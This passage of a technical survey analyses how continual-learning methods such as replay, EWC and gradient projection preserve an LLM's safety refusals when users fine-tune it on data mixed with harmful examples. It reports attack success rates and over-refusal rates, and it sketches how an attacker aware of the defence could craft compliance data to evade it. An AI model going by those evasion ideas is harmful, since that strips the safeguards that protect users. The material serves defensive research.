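| DER | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| Lisa | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 18.0 | 8.5 | 23.5 |

Once harmful examples were mixed into the training data, the user's task hardly affected the attack success rate (ASR) under plain fine-tuning. Film reviews alone had done almost no harm, but adding 500 harmful examples to them raised the ASR to 78.3%.

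A-GEM's ASR rose from 0.9% to 16.6% on mathematics, which is still some 60 points better than no protection. DER held up best of the buffer methods, including on other models. With mathematics as the task, its ASR was 7.1% on Mistral-7B and 4.0% on Gemma-2B, against 83.7% and 78.8% for plain fine-tuning, with little or no loss of mathematical skill. But SafeInstr, which needs no stored logits or new loss term, was within six points of DER on every task, so most of the benefit seems to come from showing the model safety examples at all.

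In LwF's row, all three ASRs and two of the three task scores match those for harmless data to the decimal. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree that closely, so one set of figures may be a copying error. Other results for LwF look worse. On Mistral its ASR was 12.5%, and it lowered the mathematics score from 49.8% to 36.6%. At a harmful fraction of 20%, its ASR on Llama rose to 55.6%, while DER's stayed below 5% even at 30%.

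### Did the protected models just refuse more?

Averaged over three sets of harmless prompts, models fine-tuned with DER refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of prompts, and those fine-tuned with Lisa refused up to 23.5%. The model fine-tuned without either method refused almost no prompts, harmful or harmless.

Alssum and colleagues suggest that the extra safety data made models trained with DER and Lisa more sensitive to anything that looks dangerous. For DER, the safety-aligned model may instead have already refused this often, and DER may have preserved that behaviour. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 72.4% of a hard set of harmless prompts before fine-tuning and 74.9% after fine-tuning with DER. The Llama 2 comparison has no figure for the model before fine-tuning, so it can't separate the two explanations. A provider should change the replay if DER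 adds refusals, but fix the original safety training if DER preserves existing ones.

The over-refusal tests also cover only the poisoned runs and don't include A-GEM or Refresh Learning. These two methods' ASRs of less than 1% on mathematics and code could therefore partly reflect models that refuse too readily.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

The models are small, and the only safety training they had was done by Alssum and colleagues. Fine-tuning on GSM8K can also make a model less safe when its developer has already aligned it. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* reports high ASRs for Llama-2-7b-chat after fine-tuning on GSM8K, when training and testing used the same prompt template (the fixed text around the user's question).

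The starting model matters more for the remedies. DER copies the starting model, so it can only be as safe as that model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had an ASR of 52.1% before any fine-tuning. After three tasks the ASR was 46.7% with DER and 69.6% without it, so DER successfully preserved a rather unsafe model. The 0.5% on Llama 2 depends on a starting model that refused nearly everything harmful, and on a buffer drawn from the dataset that had taught it to refuse. A company fine-tuning someone else's model may have no such dataset.

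Each model also went through only one round of fine-tuning, and the tables give one figure per setting without showing how much results vary between runs. If the experiments were repeated, large gaps, such as 66.0% against 0.5%, would surely appear again, but the order of the best three methods might change.

My larger reservation would be about the attack, if the aim is to stop deliberate misuse.

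The harmful examples were openly harmful, the test prompts were direct requests with no jailbreak, and no attacker adapted the data to the defence. A user who knew that the provider replays refusals could write examples unlike the stored ones, or use something like the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" conversations, which contain no harmful content for the replayed refusals to counteract. The results therefore apply best to users who are careless or who attack without knowing about the defence.

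### What the mechanisms have to explain

After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics data, the methods that act directly on the weights did worst, with ASRs of 44.8% for EWC and 16.0% for MagMax. The methods that constrain gradients or outputs all stayed below 3%. It isn't clear that a stronger penalty would help EWC, because on code the penalty was already strong enough that the model solved fewer than half of the problems it could otherwise solve. The penalty seems to have restricted learning without preserving whatever refusals depend on.

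A-GEM and DER performed almost equally on harmless data, but DER did better when the data included harmful examples. Both methods use the same kind of stored examples, but A-GEM changes a training step only when the step would raise the safety loss, and then only cancels the expected increase. DER pulls the model back towards its old behaviour throughout training. A-GEM's correction was enough when the user's examples disturbed refusals by accident, but it fell well short when a tenth of them taught the model to comply with harmful requests.

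## Can refusals be kept by holding the important weights in place?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protected refusals least well of the six methods that Alssum and colleagues tested on mathematics. Its advantage over replay is that the provider can discard the safety examples after rating each weight's importance to refusals once. But the penalty on moving important weights is derived through a series of approximations, most of which fit refusals poorly.

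### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, start from the posterior, which is the probability of a set of weights given the data. For safety data $D_{\text{safe}}$ and user data $D_{\text{user}}$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{safe}}, D_{\text{user}}) = \log p(D_{\text{user}} \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{safe}}) + \text{constant}.$$

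The first term on the right is the user's loss with its sign reversed. The second, the old task's posterior, contains all the information from the safety data. The only assumption so far is that the two datasets are independent given the weights. The goal under this equation is the model that training on both datasets at once would produce. The provider wants that model when the user's data are benign, but not when they are poisoned, because the best joint fit then includes the harmful answers.

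Computing the posterior of a large network is impossible in practice. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a bell curve centred on the safety-aligned weights, which turns its negative logarithm into a bowl:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_{\text{safe}}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H\, (\theta - \theta_{\text{safe}}) + \text{constant}.$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, which measure how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. The formula has no slope term, so it is accurate only if safety training ended at a minimum. It also has no higher-order terms, so the weights must stay close to their starting values during the user's training. The first condition is doubtful for refusals. Developers rarely train to an exact minimum, and a model that learned to refuse through RLHF may never have minimised the loss on the provider's stored refusals.

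The next step swaps $H$ for the Fisher information matrix, multiplied by the number of safety examples:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x;\, \theta_{\text{safe}})} \left[ \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x; \theta)\; \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x; \theta)^{\top} \right]_{\theta = \theta_{\text{safe}}}.$$

To compute the Fisher information matrix, we let the model answer safety prompts $x$, measure how strongly each weight affects each answer's probability, and average the product of these effects for every pair of weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose this matrix because it matches the second derivatives near a minimum, needs only first derivatives, and never gives a negative penalty for changing the weights. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, adds that using it in place of the second derivatives relies on near-perfect predictions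 on the old task.

The full matrix is far too large. A model with seven billion weights has about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of them, and even one rank-8 LoRA pair with 65,536 weights has 4.3 billion. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal, a single value $F_i$ for each weight. This assumes that the harm from moving one weight doesn't depend on how the others move. The result is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_{\text{safe},i})^2,$$

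where $\lambda$, which the provider tunes, takes the place of the number of safety examples. Each weight now hangs on a spring that pulls it back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer where $F_i$ is larger.

Holding the important weights in place helps only if some good solution to the user's task lies near the old weights, which the algebra assumes rather than proves. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that such a solution is likely to exist in large networks, because many different settings of the weights perform equally well.

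Their experiments supported EWC on the tasks they chose. They trained a network to read handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in one fixed way, then a second, then a third. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier versions. Holding every weight equally firmly reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the next version properly. With EWC, it learned each new version and forgot less of the earlier ones. On sets of ten Atari games, networks without EWC never learned to play more than one game at a time. Networks with it learned several, though they fell short of ten separately trained networks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They again found much less forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

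### Confident refusals get weak springs

Consider a model with a single weight $w$ that refuses a harmful prompt with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w})$. If it refuses, the derivative of the answer's log-probability is $1 - p$. If it complies, the derivative is $-p$. Averaging the squares gives the Fisher value:

$$F = p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p\,(1-p).$$

The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 at $p = 0.6$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. The confident refusal therefore gets about 24 times less protection than the hesitant one, so the same constant gradient from the user's data would move its weights about 24 times as far from their original values.

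This is partly correct behaviour. A confident refusal can absorb more movement, since $w$ has to fall by 4.6 to bring the probability from 99% down to 50%, but by only 0.41 to bring it down from 60%. But EWC measures the model's sensitivity to $w$ only once, at the start. By the time the probability reaches 50%, the true sensitivity has risen to 0.25, about 25 times its initial value, while the penalty still uses the initial value. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for the whole fall from 99% to 50% is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.0099 \times 4.6^2 \approx 0.10$, while the loss on the stored refusal rises by 0.68. A larger $\lambda$ would correct the penalty on this weight but would also strengthen it on every other weight, including those where it was about right.

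Safety training aims for confident refusals, so the penalty for changing important weights may usually be weak. This confidence is also a problem for the derivation, because replacing $H$ with $F$ requires near-perfect predictions, which push the Fisher values towards zero.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of underprotection when they added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one Atari game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the values do help identify which weights matter. But noise confined to directions that the Fisher matrix rates as having no effect lowered the score as much as noise on the low-rated weights did. They concluded that they were "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant". This result comes from a game-playing network, and it doesn't establish that saturated probabilities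 were the cause.

### Weights that act together

The diagonal shortcut causes a different kind of error. Suppose two weights have the Fisher matrix

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the factor of one half, the penalty for a move $d$ is $d^{\top} F d$. Raising both weights by 1, the move $(1, 1)$, gives a penalty of $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 3.8$. Raising one and lowering the other, the move $(1, -1)$, gives a penalty of $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$, because the two changes nearly cancel in the model's output. The diagonal version ignores the 0.9 and gives both moves a penalty of 2, which is just over half the full penalty for the harmful move and ten times the full penalty for the nearly harmless one.

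The diagonal version underestimates the penalty much more when more weights move together. If 100 weights each have a Fisher value of 1 and every pair has an off-diagonal value of 0.9, moving them all by 1 in the same direction gives a full penalty of 9,010 but a diagonal penalty of 100. This could well affect refusals, because they may depend on a direction inside the model that many weights jointly produce, and such a direction can shift a lot when each weight moves only slightly.

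### The Fisher values themselves may be poor

Software computes the Fisher diagonal in several ways, and papers rarely say which one they used. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five on image tasks. The exact version averages over every answer the model could give. That is practical with two classes, but a language model would need a separate gradient for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens. An unbiased version that takes less computation samples one answer from the model. The "empirical" version instead uses the answer in the dataset, which makes the weak-spring problem worse. For the stored refusal, it gives $(1-p)^2$, or 0.0001 at $p = 0.99$, about a hundredth of the true value.

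Two popular continual-learning libraries take a further shortcut and square the summed gradient of a whole batch, instead of squaring each example's gradient separately. If a weight's gradient is 1 for one example and -1 for another, the separate squares add to 2, but the square of the sum is 0. In a good safety set, harmful prompts push the model towards refusing and harmless look-alikes push it towards answering, so a batched estimate could rate the weights that decide between the two as unimportant.

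On a set of small photographs split into five tasks, van de Ven measured 84.9% accuracy with the exact version, 83.3% with the empirical one, 83.4% with batches of 128, and 69.5% without EWC. The differences between versions are small compared with the gain from using EWC at all. If language models behave similarly, the choice of estimate alone wouldn't explain EWC's failure on mathematics. But the best $\lambda$ differed between versions by orders of magnitude, so a provider who copies $\lambda$ from another paper could get a penalty that has almost no effect or one that stops the model learning.

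### Which explanation fits the results on refusals?

The two worked examples predict somewhat different symptoms. If the penalty is too weak on the weights behind confident refusals, the model should lose refusals while learning the user's task normally. Ignoring the links between weights should harm both refusals and task learning, because it penalises some dangerous changes too little and some useful ones too much. EWC's mathematics result looks like the first pattern, with many refusals lost and almost no loss of mathematical skill. Its code result looks more like the second, with a large loss of programming skill and some refusals still lost. However, a badly chosen $\lambda$ could also produce either pattern.

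These explanations are reasoned rather than tested, and the scores don't show which is correct. A direct test would fine-tune the same model on the same data with exact, diagonal and low-rank Fisher matrices, tune $\lambda$ separately for each, and compare attack success rates at equal task performance. Zheng and colleagues found that Fisher information poorly identified the layers where the disturbance began. This is closer to a tested cause, but it comes from their experiment on biographies.

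LoRA may add another problem because a run normally starts with one of its two thin matrices, $B$, set to zero. While $B$ is zero, changing $A$ has no effect on the product $BA$, so every weight in $A$ has a Fisher value of exactly zero. A provider who computed the penalty on fresh LoRA matrices would leave $A$ unconstrained, and would base the penalty on $B$ on the starting values of $A$, which then change during training. Computing the penalty on the combined weights $W + BA$ avoids this but takes more memory.

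### Quadratic penalties against replay

Huszár's note is mainly about using EWC with more than two tasks. With two tasks, EWC is the Laplace approximation with a diagonal Fisher matrix and an adjustable $\lambda$. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest two penalties, one anchored at the weights after task 1 and the other at the weights after task 2. But the task 1 penalty already shaped the weights after task 2, so using both penalties counts task 1 twice. Huszár instead derives a single penalty that is anchored at the latest weights and uses the sum of the earlier Fisher values.

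Safety training is task 1, so double-counting would favour refusals, and a provider might not mind that bias. But if the approximation has already failed to preserve some refusals in the first round of fine-tuning, the corrected version uses the resulting, less safe model as its new anchor and holds the weights near it.

Alssum and colleagues note that methods that store old examples generally outperform penalties in continual learning, and Zheng and colleagues found the same gap in their experiments with biographies. Replay has the advantage of measuring the old task's loss afresh at the current weights, whereas EWC relies on an approximation of that loss made before the user's training began.

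Replay doesn't always outperform penalties, however. In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) trained small two-layer networks on pairs of tasks with precisely controlled similarity. Forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. An unrelated task mostly used units that the old task had left idle, and a nearly identical task could reuse the old units without harm, but a half-similar task repurposed them. Replay had large advantages when the tasks were very similar or unrelated, but at intermediate similarity, learning with replay was so slow that penalties could do better.

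Mathematics problems have little in common with harmful requests, so replay's lead there is what we would expect from the results in Lee and colleagues' networks. EWC might do better with general instruction data, which are probably closer to safety data. The comparison is loose, though, because each task in those networks had its own output layer, while a language model uses one output layer for everything.

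### AlignGuard-LoRA: splitting the update

*Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Fisher-weighted penalty without approximating the Fisher matrix by its diagonal. Its method, AlignGuard-LoRA, works on one LoRA layer at a time, which keeps the matrix to a manageable size.

It begins by finding the eigenvectors of the layer's Fisher matrix. These are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that gives the cost of a unit move along it. In the two-weight example the directions are $(1, 1)$, with eigenvalue 1.9, and $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalue 0.1. AlignGuard-LoRA keeps the costliest directions until they account for 80% of the total. In the example $(1, 1)$ alone accounts for 95%, and in Das and colleagues' model about 32 directions per layer were enough. With these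 directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, the projection $P = UU^{\top}$ splits the update into a part that lies along them and a remainder:

$$BA = \underbrace{P\,BA}_{\Delta W_A} + \underbrace{(I - P)\,BA}_{\Delta W_T}.$$

Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{user}} + \lambda_A \lVert F^{1/2} \Delta W_A \rVert^2 + \lambda_T \lVert M^{1/2} \Delta W_T \rVert^2 + \text{collision terms}.$$

The $\lambda_A$ term restrains the sensitive part in proportion to its Fisher penalty, so the move $(1, 1)$ in the example would receive the full penalty of 3.8. The $\lambda_T$ term, which can include a weighting matrix $M$, keeps the rest stable but leaves it freer to learn. The collision terms penalize the two parts for changing the same entries of the matrix and for pointing in similar directions.

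Das and colleagues tested AlignGuard-LoRA on their own benchmark, DriftCheck, which has 5,000 unsafe and 5,000 safe prompts. Their Llama 3 model refused 91.3% of the unsafe prompts before fine-tuning, 71.4% after ordinary LoRA training on summarisation, and 92.3% after training with AlignGuard-LoRA. With AlignGuard-LoRA, the model's average score on a set of language-understanding tasks was within 0.4 points of its score with ordinary LoRA. Removing the Fisher penalty increased the loss of safety by about 17%, and removing the split increased it by 22%. They also moved the weights along individual eigenvectors, and refusals fell more along those with larger eigenvalues. This is the most direct evidence so far that Fisher information can be used to locate what refusals depend on.

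Inconsistencies in the paper make these numbers hard to rely on. Its main claim is a reduction in safety loss of up to 50%, yet the refusal rates show no loss at all. One collision term penalises the angle between $\Delta W_A$ and $\Delta W_T$. The projection makes them perpendicular by definition, so the term should always be zero, but the paper reports that removing it weakens safety. The tests are also limited. All the refusal results come from one model, and DriftCheck's safe prompts are questions such as what the official language of Suriname is, which would reveal little about over-refusal.

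More important for the method, the paper gives conflicting accounts of which data go into the Fisher matrix. The gradients come from the user's task loss in the main description, but from "alignment-sensitive tokens" in an appendix. If they come from safety data, AlignGuard-LoRA is EWC with a better Fisher matrix. If they come from the user's data, it most heavily penalises changes in the directions to which the user's task is most sensitive, which would protect refusals only where refusals depend on the same directions.

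### Other ways to rate importance

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models*, dropped the Fisher matrix because it took too much computation. They alternated between training Llama 2 models to follow instructions and training them on human preferences, using an EWC-style penalty to limit changes to weights that were important for the other kind of training. They counted a block of weights as important if it had changed a lot during that other training. This avoids a problem with the Fisher matrix, which can give a low rating to the weights behind a confident refusal and so protect them only weakly.

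The formula for importance may undo much of the benefit. It sets a block's importance in proportion to $e^{C_i}$, where $C_i$ is the mean squared change of the block's weights. If the weights in one block move by 0.01 and those in another by 0.001, the two importances differ by only about 0.01%, so the penalty is nearly uniform, like the one that failed on the shuffled digits. The 7B model produced better summaries than standard RLHF, with a GPT-4 win rate of 72.5% against 63.8%, but the alternation could explain that, and the experiments tested summaries and dialogue, not refusals.

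A low-rank Fisher matrix keeps the links between weights and stores only a few directions. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, took this to the extreme of a single direction, in models that generate images by removing noise. They used a model small enough to compute the full matrix for comparison. The diagonal version had a relative error of nearly 1.0 throughout, about what a matrix of zeros would score. (The 100-weight example gives 0.99.) Their version is

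$$F \approx \alpha\, u u^{\top}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda \alpha}{2} \left( u \cdot (\theta - \theta_{\text{old}}) \right)^2,$$

where $u$ is the average gradient on the old task. Combined with replay, it more than halved forgetting on a large image dataset. They see the two as complementary, with replay steering the model towards weights that suit both tasks and the penalty limiting drift.

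One direction was enough in image models because, at high noise levels, the gradients of different examples point almost the same way. The gradients of refusal examples may not. The average safety gradient is also close to zero if safety training ended near a minimum, so a provider would probably have to use the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as $u$ instead, and might need several eigenvectors. With a very large $\lambda$, this kind of penalty blocks all movement along the chosen directions and leaves every other direction free. Gradient projection applies much the same restriction directly to each training step, without a $\lambda$ to tune.

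## How does removing part of a gradient protect refusals?

Gradient projection removes part of the gradient so that, to first order, the training step can't raise the safety loss. Like replay, it needs stored safety examples throughout training. The versions tested on refusals nearly always combine projection with extra training towards safe behaviour, so it is hard to tell how much projection itself contributes.

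### Deriving the rule

If a training step moves the weights by $-\eta d$ instead of $-\eta\, g_{\text{user}}$, the safety loss changes, to first order, by $-\eta\, g_{\text{safe}} \cdot d$. It therefore doesn't rise as long as $g_{\text{safe}} \cdot d \ge 0$. The user gradient fails this condition whenever its dot product with the safety gradient is negative.

The provider still wants the model to learn the user's task, so it looks for the allowed direction closest to the user gradient:

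$$\min_d \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d - g_{\text{user}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_{\text{safe}} \cdot d \ge 0.$$

Without a conflict, the answer is the user gradient itself. With one, the closest allowed direction is at right angles to the safety gradient, and the shortest way there runs along the safety gradient. Setting $d = g_{\text{user}} + c\, g_{\text{safe}}$ and requiring $g_{\text{safe}} \cdot d = 0$ gives

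$$c = -\frac{g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}, \qquad d = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}.$$

The dot product is negative in a conflict, so $c$ is positive, and removing the harmful part of the user gradient is the same as adding some of the safety gradient. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) rewrites this kind of projection as a weighted sum of the two gradients, with weights that change from step to step. Projection is therefore a form of replay that is used only during a conflict.

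### From GEM to gradient surgery

The rule goes back to *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017), which introduced gradient episodic memory (GEM) for long sequences of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato decided against simply training on the stored examples, because the network would overfit them. They also rejected distillation, because holding old outputs fixed would prevent new training from improving performance on old tasks. Instead, they used a constraint that lets the losses on old tasks fall but not rise.

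GEM has a separate constraint for each old task. There is no simple formula for a step that satisfies several constraints at once, so GEM solves a small optimisation problem whenever a step would break one of them. On 20 tasks of rotated digits, with one pass through the data, GEM reached an average accuracy of 86%, compared with 55% for elastic weight consolidation and 53% for plain training. Accuracy on old tasks rose by 5 points on average as the network learned later ones, though with five passes it fell by 2 points.

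Lopez-Paz and Ranzato explicitly assume that the loss is close to linear over one step and that the stored examples represent the old task. The second assumption is hard to meet for refusals, because a constraint computed on stored requests about fraud and weapons may do little to protect refusals of other kinds of request that were not stored.

In *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) replaced GEM's separate constraints with a single constraint on the average loss over old tasks, estimated from a random batch of stored examples. With only one constraint, the formula above gives the adjusted gradient directly. They note that GEM gives better guarantees for the worst-affected old task, while A-GEM gives better guarantees for average accuracy.

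That difference could matter for refusals. Suppose the loss on fraud refusals has gradient $(1, 0)$, the loss on weapons refusals has gradient $(0, 1)$, and the user gradient is $(2, -1)$. The average safety gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and its dot product with the user gradient is 0.5, so A-GEM leaves the user gradient unchanged. But the weapons loss rises, because $(0, 1) \cdot (2, -1) = -1$. GEM would change the user gradient to $(2, 0)$. Similarly, a step that makes the model refuse more of everything may lower the average loss over harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful, even though the model gets worse at answering the harmless ones. Separate constraints for the two kinds of prompt would detect this, but none of the refusal methods below uses them.

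The name "gradient surgery" comes from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which is about training a network on several tasks at once. The paper's method, PCGrad, treats the tasks symmetrically because none of them is an old task that needs protection. When two tasks' gradients conflict, PCGrad projects each gradient onto the plane perpendicular to the other and adds the results.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to predict where training will end up. The existing convergence proof covers only two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and it shows only that training reaches a point where no small step improves both losses. The model could still be quite unsafe at that point.

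### SafeGrad step by step

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, apply A-GEM's one-sided projection to refusals and add a steady dose of replay. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of the user's examples and compute $g_{\text{user}}$.
2. Draw a batch of stored safety examples and compute $g_{\text{safe}}$.
3. If $g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}} < 0$, replace the user gradient with its projection. Otherwise keep it. Call the result $g'_{\text{user}}$.
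4. Add the safety gradient back: $g_{\text{final}} = g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}}$, where $\rho$ is 1 by default.
5. Update the weights with $g_{\text{final}}$.

The safety loss comes in two versions. The simpler one is the ordinary training loss on written refusals. The main one is a form of distillation:

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_{\text{safe}}}(\cdot \mid x)\, \Vert\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right].$$

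Here $x$ is a stored safety prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the current model's output probabilities are from those of the safety-aligned model, and is zero when they match.

For example, a model with two weights might have a user gradient of $(2, -3)$ and a safety gradient of $(1, 1)$. The gradients conflict because their dot product, $2 - 3 = -1$, is negative. The safety gradient's squared length is 2, so projection adds half the safety gradient to the user gradient, which gives $(2.5, -2.5)$. Adding the whole safety gradient then gives $(3.5, -1.5)$. The table shows the first-order change in each loss, in multiples of the learning rate $\eta$, with two other methods for comparison.

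| Step direction | Vector | Safety loss | User's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | (2, −3) | +1 | −13 |
| Projection only (A-GEM) | (2.5, −2.5) | 0 | −12.5 |
| Projection plus safety gradient (SafeGrad) | (3.5, −1.5) | −2 | −11.5 |
| Safety gradient without projection (replay) | (3, −2) | −1 | −12 |
| Both gradients projected (PCGrad) | (3.65, −1.73) | −1.92 | −12.5 |

Replay without projection already lowers the safety loss here, so projection isn't always necessary. In general, the safety loss rises despite adding $\rho\, g_{\text{safe}}$ only if the user gradient is more than $\rho / |\cos|$ times as long as the safety gradient, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between them. SafeGrad has no such limit, because projection removes the conflicting component however long the user gradient is.

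The guarantee holds for the gradient, but not necessarily for the step that the model takes. Yi and colleagues train with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. If it halves the first weight's step, the projected gradient $(2.5, -2.5)$ becomes $(1.25, -2.5)$. Its dot product with the safety gradient is then $-1.25$, so the safety loss would rise. Yi and colleagues plot the cosine after surgery and find it fixed at zero, but they measure it before the optimiser rescales the step, so the plot only confirms the arithmetic of the projection.

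### How strong is the conflict?

Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients for several harmful fractions.

| Harmful fraction | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Projection removes a share of the user gradient's squared length equal to the square of the cosine. At a cosine of −0.16, that is only about 2.6%. First-order progress on the user's loss falls by the same share, so even when every example is harmful, the model fits the harmful answers about 97% as fast as it would without projection.

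A cosine of −0.16 is still far larger in magnitude than the 0.001 or so typical of two random directions in a space of a million weights, and a small effect can add up over a thousand steps. But removing so little of the gradient seems unlikely to stop a model from learning to comply by itself. The model can still fit the harmful answers along directions that don't affect the stored refusals to first order, and those directions may well affect its answers to new harmful prompts.

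The size of the correction also depends on the lengths of the gradients. Projection adds $|\cos| \cdot \lVert g_{\text{user}} \rVert / \lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert$ times the safety gradient. If the gradients are equally long and the cosine is −0.16, projection adds 0.16 times the safety gradient, while step 4 adds all of it. If the user gradient is 20 times longer, with the same cosine, projection adds 3.2 times the safety gradient, which is more than step 4 adds. The second case is realistic early in training, because a model that still behaves like the original has a short safety gradient, and in the distillation version that gradient starts at exactly zero. Yi and colleagues report cosines but not lengths, so we can't tell from their data whether projection or step 4 usually adds more.

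The 0.02 for harmless data suggests that projection removes little on average. Yet harmless fine-tuning does weaken refusals, and A-GEM prevented nearly all of the damage in Alssum and colleagues' harmless runs. The average may hide conflicts in individual batches. The damage may also begin through curvature and produce a conflict only once the model has drifted. A-GEM would then catch the conflict because it checks at every step.

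### Does the protection come from projection or from the added gradient?

A model with a single weight $w$ shows what each part could contribute. The safety loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$, which is lowest at $w = -1$, and the user's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 1$. Training starts at the safe value, $w = -1$.

Replay with equal weights settles at 0, halfway between the two. A-GEM takes one step away from $-1$, because the safety gradient is zero there and so shows no conflict. On the next step it detects a conflict, and projection leaves nothing of the user gradient, so the model stays where it is, slightly less safe than before. SafeGrad takes the same first step, but then the added safety gradient moves the model back towards $-1$. So projection stops the user's data from pulling against the refusals, while the added gradient repairs damage that has already happened.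 (A real model has many other directions in which it can keep learning the user's task.)

Yi and colleagues' runs with 20% harmful data come closest to testing how removing part of a gradient protects refusals. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews, and gave each defence 100 safety examples. Llama Guard 3 then judged the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. The percentage it judged harmful is an attack success rate (ASR), though the paper calls it a harmful score.

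| Method | ASR | Review accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.1% | 94.4% |
| Lisa | 43.3% | 93.9% |
| SafeInstr | 32.7% | 93.8% |
| SafeGrad with ordinary safety loss | 11.7% | 93.7% |
| SafeGrad with distribution matching | 4.4% | 93.5% |

The 21-point gap between SafeInstr and the simpler SafeGrad may not come from projection alone, because SafeGrad also puts more weight on safety. SafeInstr mixes its 100 safety examples into the user's 1,000, so they make up one example in eleven. SafeGrad draws a batch of safety examples at every step and gives their gradient the same weight as the user's, which increases the weight on safety roughly tenfold. The further drop from 11.7% to 4.4% is also hard to attribute, because changing the safety loss changes both the gradient that SafeGrad adds and the direction that it protects.

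Yi and colleagues don't report an ablation that switches off only SafeGrad's projection, keeping its safety batches, loss and $\rho$, which would isolate the projection's effect. Nor do they report one that keeps the projection and sets $\rho$ to zero. They did vary $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 with the projection on, and the ASR fell only from 4.4% to 3.4%, so the exact value of $\rho$ hardly affects the ASR in that range.

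A-GEM is, in effect, SafeGrad with $\rho$ set to zero, so Alssum and colleagues' poisoned runs give a rough idea of what projection does alone. It did no better than the modest amount of replay in SafeInstr, and usually did worse. A-GEM's ASR was more than twice SafeInstr's on mathematics and reviews, and about equal to it on code. However, SafeGrad's ASR barely rose as the harmful fraction grew from 5% to 25%, while SafeInstr's rose steeply. This is roughly what the one-weight model predicts if projection keeps training from settling on a compromise between refusing and fitting the user's data. The added safety gradient probably provides most of the protection when there are few harmful examples, with projection mattering more as their number grows.

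It is also unclear how much of the 4.4% reflects better judgement. Yi and colleagues describe the safety set as harmful prompts with safe responses. They didn't measure over-refusal, and the film-review labelling task wouldn't reveal it.

### What surgery costs

Yi and colleagues measured GPU use in gigabyte-hours, which is memory multiplied by the time it is in use. Plain fine-tuning took 7.32 gigabyte-hours, SafeGrad with the ordinary safety loss took 14.43, and SafeGrad with distribution matching took 27.71. SafeGrad with the ordinary loss takes about twice as much as plain fine-tuning, mainly because it computes a second gradient at every step. Distribution matching nearly doubles the figure again because it keeps a copy of the original model in memory and runs it on the safety examples. A provider could probably avoid much of this second increase by running the original model once and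 storing its outputs, as Dark Experience Replay does with logits. Lisa took 18.31 gigabyte-hours, more than SafeGrad with the ordinary loss, and protected far less.

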